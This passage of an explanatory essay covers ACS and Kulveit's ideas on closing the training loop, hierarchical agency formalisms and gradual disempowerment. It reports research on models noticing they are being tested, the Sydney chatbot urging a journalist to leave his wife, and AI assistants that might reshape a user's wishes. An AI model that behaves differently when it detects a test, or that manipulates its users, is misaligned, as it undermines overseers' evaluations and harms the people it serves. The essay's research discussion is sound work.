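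The comparison with animals also offers an explanation of hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact. *Predictive Minds* describes an imaginary person whose only sense is overhearing conversations, which switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. To predict the next words, this person would have to treat fantasy worlds as seriously as current affairs. Kulveit and colleagues suggested presenting training documents in a steadier context and helping the model distinguish its own words from the user's.

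They expected developers to close the loop for commercial reasons, and described three ways it could happen, from the loosest to the tightest. A model's published text could end up in its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune later versions on users' conversations, or a model could learn continuously while in use. Closing the loop would lead the model to make the world more like its predictions, even if it didn't want anything. In an example from the April post, a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people repeat the explanation online, and the next round of training reinforces whatever produced it.

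The other effect would be greater self-awareness. Kulveit and colleagues imagined a person who sees only the feeds of dozens of security cameras and has to work out which figure on the screens is them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would be much quicker. Filan pointed out that the person could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that such methods exist but thought they were slower and less reliable.

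Filan objected that a language model already reads each word it writes, so perhaps the loop is closed. Kulveit answered that this happens only while the model is running and does not change what it has learned. Most of the model's deep understanding comes from earlier training without the loop, and Kulveit speculated that a sense of cause and effect is hard to add late.

By 2026 developers had closed part of the loop. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes, a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which the model also learns how its environment responds as an active area of research. Models now learn from their actions, but mostly in practice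 environments. *Predictive Minds* had already counted such training as a minimal version of the loop, because nothing the model does in deployment comes back to it. People also still decide what counts as success, and Wen (2025) criticises this in *The Missing Reward* and argues for using active inference instead.

### Does situational awareness need the loop?

Von Stengel's guess about situational awareness is closely related to the prediction in *Predictive Minds*, but stronger. *Predictive Minds* predicts that a tighter loop increases self-awareness, while von Stengel guesses that situational awareness would not readily arise without a loop.

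The stages of training give a rough way to check. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate good answers, and many then train it on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning comes last and is usually the only stage in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. The Olmo 3 models are convenient for this check because their developers released versions from every stage.

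*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) reports how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be facing a test. The researchers used 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests, and sampled eight responses to each. The base model mentioned this in about 1.2% of its readable reasoning. Imitation training increased the rate sharply, and training on pairs reduced it. Reinforcement learning then raised it by about half on average between the first and last versions measured. At OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that the rate on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning of o3, which had not trained on such tests.

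These results support the weaker prediction. The early rise from imitation is a problem for the stronger one, but Olmo was imitating answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1. In a sample of those answers, 21% mentioned a possible test. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, so Olmo may have copied the habit from a system that had the loop. Von Stengel had expected ancestry to be messier in technology than in plants.

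Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at internal activity instead. In all six open models they studied, they found a signal that separates test questions from ordinary users' messages. The best layer of each model scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Olmo base models already had the signal, and imitation strengthened it. But the signal barely predicted when a model would write that it was being tested. A model might also recognise test questions as a kind of text without knowing that it is being tested.

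Two other experiments come closer to self-knowledge. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models predict the next word with more confidence when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, but the base models they tested did not. In Olmo, the effect appeared after imitation and grew only modestly with reinforcement learning. This surprised them because the stages before reinforcement learning do not train a model on its own output. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted a concept such as "bread" into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Base models could not distinguish these trials from trials with no insertion. Training on pairs of answers gave models some ability to do so, but imitation alone did not.

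So some modest forms of self-recognition can arise without reinforcement learning on the model's own actions. It is still unclear whether a fuller self-model can. Even recent base models don't provide a clean test, because the internet now contains a lot of text by and about language models. This is the loosest of the three loops, and Kulveit used it to explain why other companies' models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. A better test would remove all such text from the training data of two otherwise identical models and let only one of them learn from its own actions. None of these experiments did that. If imitation can pass situational awareness from one model to another, developers who hoped to prevent situational awareness would also have to check which models had written their training data.

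## The search for a mathematics of agents made of agents, 2022 to 2026

ACS hoped that active inference might describe groups of agents as well as single minds. The 2023 post had called for maps that cover both, but ACS thought nobody had a good formal map of the relation between an agent and the smaller agents inside it. One can therefore read the theory of hierarchical agency, the most ambitious project at ACS, as an attempt to fill this gap in the space of maps. This is an interpretation. The project is older than the post, and Kulveit has explained it without mentioning the two spaces.

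### Vertical game theory

Game theory gives exact meanings to words like "threat" and "cooperation" for two firms setting prices or two states with nuclear weapons. ACS calls this tradition "horizontal" and wants a "vertical game theory" for superagents and their subagents.

One of the group's examples is a cult. Someone who complains that a movement is turning its followers into cultists is describing a superagent that changes its own members, so that they become less like agents and the movement becomes more like one. Another example is a conflict between a company and one of its teams. A game theorist could treat the two as players, but the model would leave out the fact that both consist of people whose loyalty is one of the things they are fighting over.

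Kulveit compares the situation to the time before John von Neumann and others created game theory. People already knew a lot about conflict and cooperation, but the knowledge was scattered across military manuals, gambling, board games and ethics, and few would have expected mathematics to help. Knowledge about wholes and parts is now similarly scattered across sociology, economics, political science and evolutionary biology. The comparison suggests only that a vertical game theory is possible, since no one has found a simple theory for many other subjects where knowledge is scattered. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit called the project "a bit of a moonshot" and pointed out that inventing game theory took some of the best mathematicians of the last century.

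One reader of the 2022 announcement replied that economists already study vertical relations. Organisational economics includes a lot of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. The reader thought ACS could borrow some of it, but added that these fields also have unsolved problems, perhaps because the phenomena are too complex for simple solutions. This existing work is a good reason to doubt that the gap is as wide as ACS suggests. But a typical model in that literature describes a contract between an employer and a worker. Such models cover little of how workers make up a firm, or how a firm can change what its workers want.

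### What a divided person wants

The theory is also meant to apply inside one person. The 2022 announcement included a toy model of a human, H, made of parts p₁, p₂ and so on. The parts share one picture of the world but have different goals, and a rule, Σ, combines those goals into a decision. An alignment method takes H and produces an AI system that is supposed to be aligned with H.

Suppose an AI assistant plans somebody's evening. One part of the person wants to see friends and values this at 5. Two other parts, ambition and thrift, would rather stay at home and work, and each values this at 1. If Σ is a majority vote, the person stays at home. If Σ adds up the values, the person goes out, because 5 is more than 2. An assistant could be aligned with either result. It could also influence the person until the wish to see friends faded and all the parts agreed. ACS was particularly worried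 about this last possibility, because on some definitions of alignment an aligned AI would have a reason to make its user less divided.

Kulveit gave Filan the example of Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became famous in 2023 for urging a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft's public relations department did not want this. But Microsoft had also told the model to be engaging, and a clever model might have guessed that the journalist was hoping for a juicy interview, which he got. Kulveit argued that almost anything Sydney did could count as aligned with some reading of the conflicting wishes it had been given. His argument is as much a criticism of the word "aligned" as a diagnosis of Sydney.

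Yudkowsky long ago proposed a solution called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown closer to the people they wish to be. Kulveit does not consider this a solution, because it has no equations for how conflicting wishes should develop. A theory would have to distinguish good development, such as outgrowing childish wishes, from bad, such as letting one drive suppress the rest. Kulveit would most like to express kindness in mathematics, in the sense of a whole that is kind to its parts.

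Waiting for smarter AI to resolve this may not be safe, because a balance between conflicting wishes may depend on how intelligent the parties are. Kulveit suggested testing this with board games. Researchers would take a position whose value is known for players of a certain strength and see whether the value changes when the players get stronger. If it often does, a compromise among an AI system's instructions might not hold as the system becomes more intelligent.

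### Three requirements

By late 2024 Kulveit had abandoned several introductions to the subject as drafts and tried explaining it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The edited conversation, which Kulveit (2024) published as *Hierarchical Agency*, sets three requirements for a good formalism:

- **The same type at every level.** If the employees are agents in the mathematics, the company has to be an agent too. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract is a different kind of object.
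- **Enough expressiveness for real situations.** The theory has to describe conflicts between levels, and a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense. Different levels must be able to hold different beliefs, and to have goals about each other.
- **Intentions.** The objects have to represent something like beliefs and goals.

The table compares four candidate theories against these requirements. The main criticism or praise of each is Kulveit's, and the other entries follow from how the theories are usually set up.

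| Formalism | Same type at every level? | Expressive enough? | Represents intentions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social choice theory, on how groups combine preferences | Partly: a group can have a preference, but a vote may yield only a decision | No: influence runs only from members to group | Preferences, but usually not beliefs |
| Markets of traders | Partly: prices resemble beliefs, but the market is not itself a trader | Influence runs both ways, but only through trade | Yes for traders, doubtful for the market |
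| Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's theory of agents and environments | Yes | Good for choices | Poorly: suited to actions rather than beliefs or goals |
| Active inference | Yes: everything is roughly a belief | Promising, but nobody has worked it out for cases like the cult | Yes: a goal is a kind of expectation |

Of the established theories, market models come closest to describing agents made of agents. Filan mentioned two models from alignment research in which a single reasoner works internally as a market. In one, simple traders bet on whether mathematical statements are true. In the other, tiny agents bid for control of the reasoner's next action and receive whatever reward follows. Kulveit liked that the levels interact in such models but thought bids were too limited a way for them to do so. People in a firm also advise each other and make deals outside the market, and a person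 may sabotage their own plans. A pure market can also force out a part that is poor or slow. Filan pointed out that the second model avoids this by giving every bidder a regular income. However, its designers had to add that income because the market itself did not produce it.

Two commenters on the dialogue also questioned the first requirement. One warned that in physics, the rules for a few particles may look nothing like the rules for many. If firms differ from people in the same way, a theory that treats both as the same type of object will leave out whatever makes firms distinctive. The other commenter thought mobs, companies and countries were less agent-like than people, so the theory might need degrees of agency. That suggestion fits Kulveit's definition of an agent, which already makes agency a matter of degree.

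### Two players who flip coins

Kulveit admitted he had no satisfactory explanation of what makes a collection of agents an agent. A reviewer of the dialogue, apparently the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, suggested a small model that gives an exact answer in simple cases.

In this model, an agent makes one decision. It counts as having intent if someone can attribute to it a belief about the world and a utility for each outcome that make its decision better than every available alternative. The definition excludes ties because otherwise anyone could explain any decision by saying that the agent did not care what happened.

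Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin, and both flip. The first player might want the results to match but believe that the other player can anticipate a definite choice and do the opposite. Choosing heads or tails would then give a match with probability 0, and flipping would give one with probability ½, so flipping is the single best decision. The second player might want the results to differ but believe that the first can anticipate and copy a definite choice. Flipping is again the single best decision, so both players have intent.

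The pair does not. Flipping two coins makes the outcomes HH, HT, TH and TT equally likely, so if the pair has a utility function *u*, its expected utility is

¼[*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)].

An average of four numbers is never larger than the largest. If HH has the highest utility, for example, the pair would do at least as well by both choosing heads. So no utility function makes the two coin flips the single best joint decision. If both players had chosen heads, the pair could have intent, because a utility of 1 for HH and 0 for everything else makes that choice better than any other.

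The model meets the first requirement because it describes groups and individuals in the same way. It also shows that a group can lack a goal even though every member has one. But whether it treats a group as having a goal depends on who else is in the world. If an opponent punishes predictable pairs, two coin flips could again be the best joint decision, just as a football team may have good reason to vary its tactics at random. The model can also attribute far-fetched beliefs, as with the mind-reading opponent, whereas Kulveit's definition requires a description that is short and predicts well. The model also has no way for a group to change its members.

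The reviewer called the model "extremely simplistic" and thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents. The reviewer also hoped that, as a by-product, somebody could show when a system of agents can be treated as one agent. Alignment researchers might then be able to treat a divided human as one agent and stop worrying about the parts.

### Agents as probability distributions

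A much more developed attempt is due to Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. It borrows from active inference the idea that an agent predicts, and so in a sense favours, the outcomes it tries to bring about. An agent is then just a probability distribution over outcomes. To combine agents P₁ to Pₙ into one, Lee and colleagues use logarithmic pooling:

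P(*o*) = (1/Z) · P₁(*o*)^β₁ · … · Pₙ(*o*)^βₙ.

The weights β add up to 1 and represent each member's influence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is another distribution, so the group is the same type of object as its members. Agent *i* values an outcome *o* at ln Pᵢ(*o*), which is high for outcomes the agent considers likely. This definition of value comes from machine learning, where language models are trained to give high log-probability to the text they see. An agent benefits from joining a group if the average of ln Pᵢ is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

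In a simple example, two friends with equal weight are choosing how to spend an evening. Each would go to a restaurant with probability 0.9. The first would go to the cinema with probability 0.08 and the theatre with probability 0.02, and the second has these two probabilities reversed. The geometric means of their probabilities are 0.9 for the restaurant and 0.04 for each of the others. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives pooled probabilities of about 0.918 for the restaurant and 0.041 for each of the others. Each friend's second choice becomes less likely, but the restaurant, which both like best, becomes more likely, so each friend's score rises from about −0.375 to −0.360.

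Linear pooling, which takes the plain average of the two distributions, would leave the restaurant at 0.9 and give the cinema and the theatre 0.05 each. Both scores would fall to about −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. It amounts to picking one member at random to decide for everyone, and each member does badly when somebody with opposite tastes is picked.

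Even logarithmic pooling fails if there are only two outcomes. If the friends choose the restaurant with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, the pooled probability lies between the two, and the keener friend loses. If one prefers the restaurant and the other the cinema, both lose. With three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which everyone gains, but some sets of agents are incompatible whatever weights they have.

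Two further theorems concern members that are themselves made of subagents. The first shows that replacing a member with its subagents leaves the group's distribution unchanged, provided they divide its weight in the right way. The theory therefore gives the same answer whether a firm is described as departments or as people. The second shows that a member can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a merger may be good for a sales department but bad for somebody in it.

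This is real progress on the first requirement. The theory is less convincing on the third, because it uses one distribution for both what an agent expects and what it wants. People expect many things they don't want, such as rain on a holiday. The scoring rule is also odd, because each friend would score highest by going to the restaurant every night. It treats the occasional film as a weaker wish and can't represent a liking for variety. The model's expressiveness is limited too. It describes how fixed parts combine at one moment and has no term for what the whole wants its parts to become, so it cannot yet describe the cult.

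Another difficulty is that any agent can be split into any number of different subagents, as Lee and colleagues prove. A reader of the 2022 announcement had noticed something similar about neural networks. One can describe a three-layer network as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training process is exactly the same. If every system has endless decompositions, researchers need a way to pick out the useful ones. Dennett's test could do this by keeping only the parts whose beliefs and goals help somebody predict the whole.

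The paper also applies the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after a villain in Nintendo's games. This is the idea that training a language model to play a good character, "Luigi", can make its opposite, "Waluigi", easier to bring out. Lee and colleagues prove a version of it for their model. If Luigi's weight goes up while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, a component opposed to Luigi must gain weight unless other well-behaved components lose some. They also prove that, for the same small change in the model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone.

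The first result depends heavily on the condition that behaviour barely changes. Developers who train a model to be good usually want its behaviour to change, and if they allow a large enough change, the theorem no longer implies a stronger Waluigi. Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such characters in any particular model.

### Coalitions, and doubts about the mathematics

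Richard Ngo, one of the paper's three authors, works on a theory of "coalitional agency" and prefers that word to Kulveit's "hierarchical". A hierarchical theory can give each of its three layers a completely different role, whereas coalitions tend to divide into smaller coalitions, as Western civilisation does into countries and countries into provinces. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since Kulveit also wants a theory that works the same way at every scale. But "coalition" suggests members who joined by choice, which suits political parties better than cells or cults.

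Ngo also considers two agents that each want cake and agree to merge into a single expected-utility maximiser that cares equally about both. The merged agent may give all the cake to whichever of them is easier to supply. Before they know which one that will be, each expects to get more cake on average than from an even split. Ngo thinks such agreements fail as soon as the bargaining is less than ideal. The agent left with no cake has good reason to break the agreement. Ngo takes this as a hint that expected utility theory is missing something about coalitions, though its defenders can treat theaforementioned problem as a minor complication.

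Some readers doubted the whole approach. One commenter on the dialogue observed that economics, politics and psychology use mathematics for parts of their subjects but rely on many other tools to understand the whole. The commenter worried that the culture of AI alignment leads its most serious people to overvalue formal methods. The commenter also thought that subagents describe a human mind poorly, and that the idea is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists.

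Kulveit replied that the theory is needed to specify how an AI system's values should develop, and that an equation would hold up better than words as the system becomes more intelligent. For example, developers could train a model to reduce an exact measure of the gap between two probability distributions, or they could tell it in English to make what it reads less surprising. The English instruction depends on how the model interprets "surprising", and Kulveit expected heavy training on it to produce strange results. The commenter then understood the motive but still did not believe in the subagents. Both can be right, because an exact definition of fairness between parts would be very useful if minds had such parts, but an exact definition of the wrong thing would also hold up as intelligence increased.

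The same commenter asked if the important question was simply whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit answered that "top" has nothing to do with power here. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent of its members, but it is much weaker than they are.

### Firms that run on AI

Companies and states are a more worrying case than the tea society. Kulveit told Filan that these institutions could gradually move their thinking from human brains to AI and remain agents throughout, while the people in them lost influence. Kulveit and others have since called this danger "gradual disempowerment". Institutions now have practical reasons to treat people fairly well, because they need human minds and people can bargain. Kulveit compared a future without that need to countries rich in oil or diamonds, which can fund themselves without relying much on their citizens and tend to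 be less democratic.

Filan objected that Norway and Australia are democracies despite having plenty of natural resources. Kulveit thought such countries had usually built decent institutions before the resources mattered, and that single exceptions are weak evidence against an average tendency. If that is right, the order matters for AI too, and people would do better to secure their position in institutions before AI does most of the thinking there. Ideally, a vertical game theory would show which arrangements keep a superagent kind to members it no longer needs.

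*A Phylogeny of Agents* applies the idea to an extreme case, a company staffed entirely by AI systems. One can describe this company as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a black box that maximises utility, and it may count as aligned on one description and misaligned on another. For example, every AI worker might deal honestly with the colleagues it trades with while the company overcharges customers who can't go elsewhere, so an inspector who checked only the workers would find nothing wrong.

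Such a company would be harder to describe than a human one. Game theory usually assumes a fixed set of players, as one commenter on the dialogue complained, but this company could start a thousand workers in the morning and shut them down at night. It is also unclear what would count as one worker. In March 2025 Kulveit published a post on AI individuality named after Pando, an aspen grove in Utah whose thousands of trunks share one root system. A thousand copies of one model have a similar common root, so one could call them a thousand subagents or a single agent in a thousand places. The company could also make its workers loyal by rewriting their instructions or retraining them, whereas a human firm has to persuade or pay its staff. The model of Lee and colleagues could represent the company before and after such a change as two different pools, but explaining why the company made the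 change would require an additional theory.
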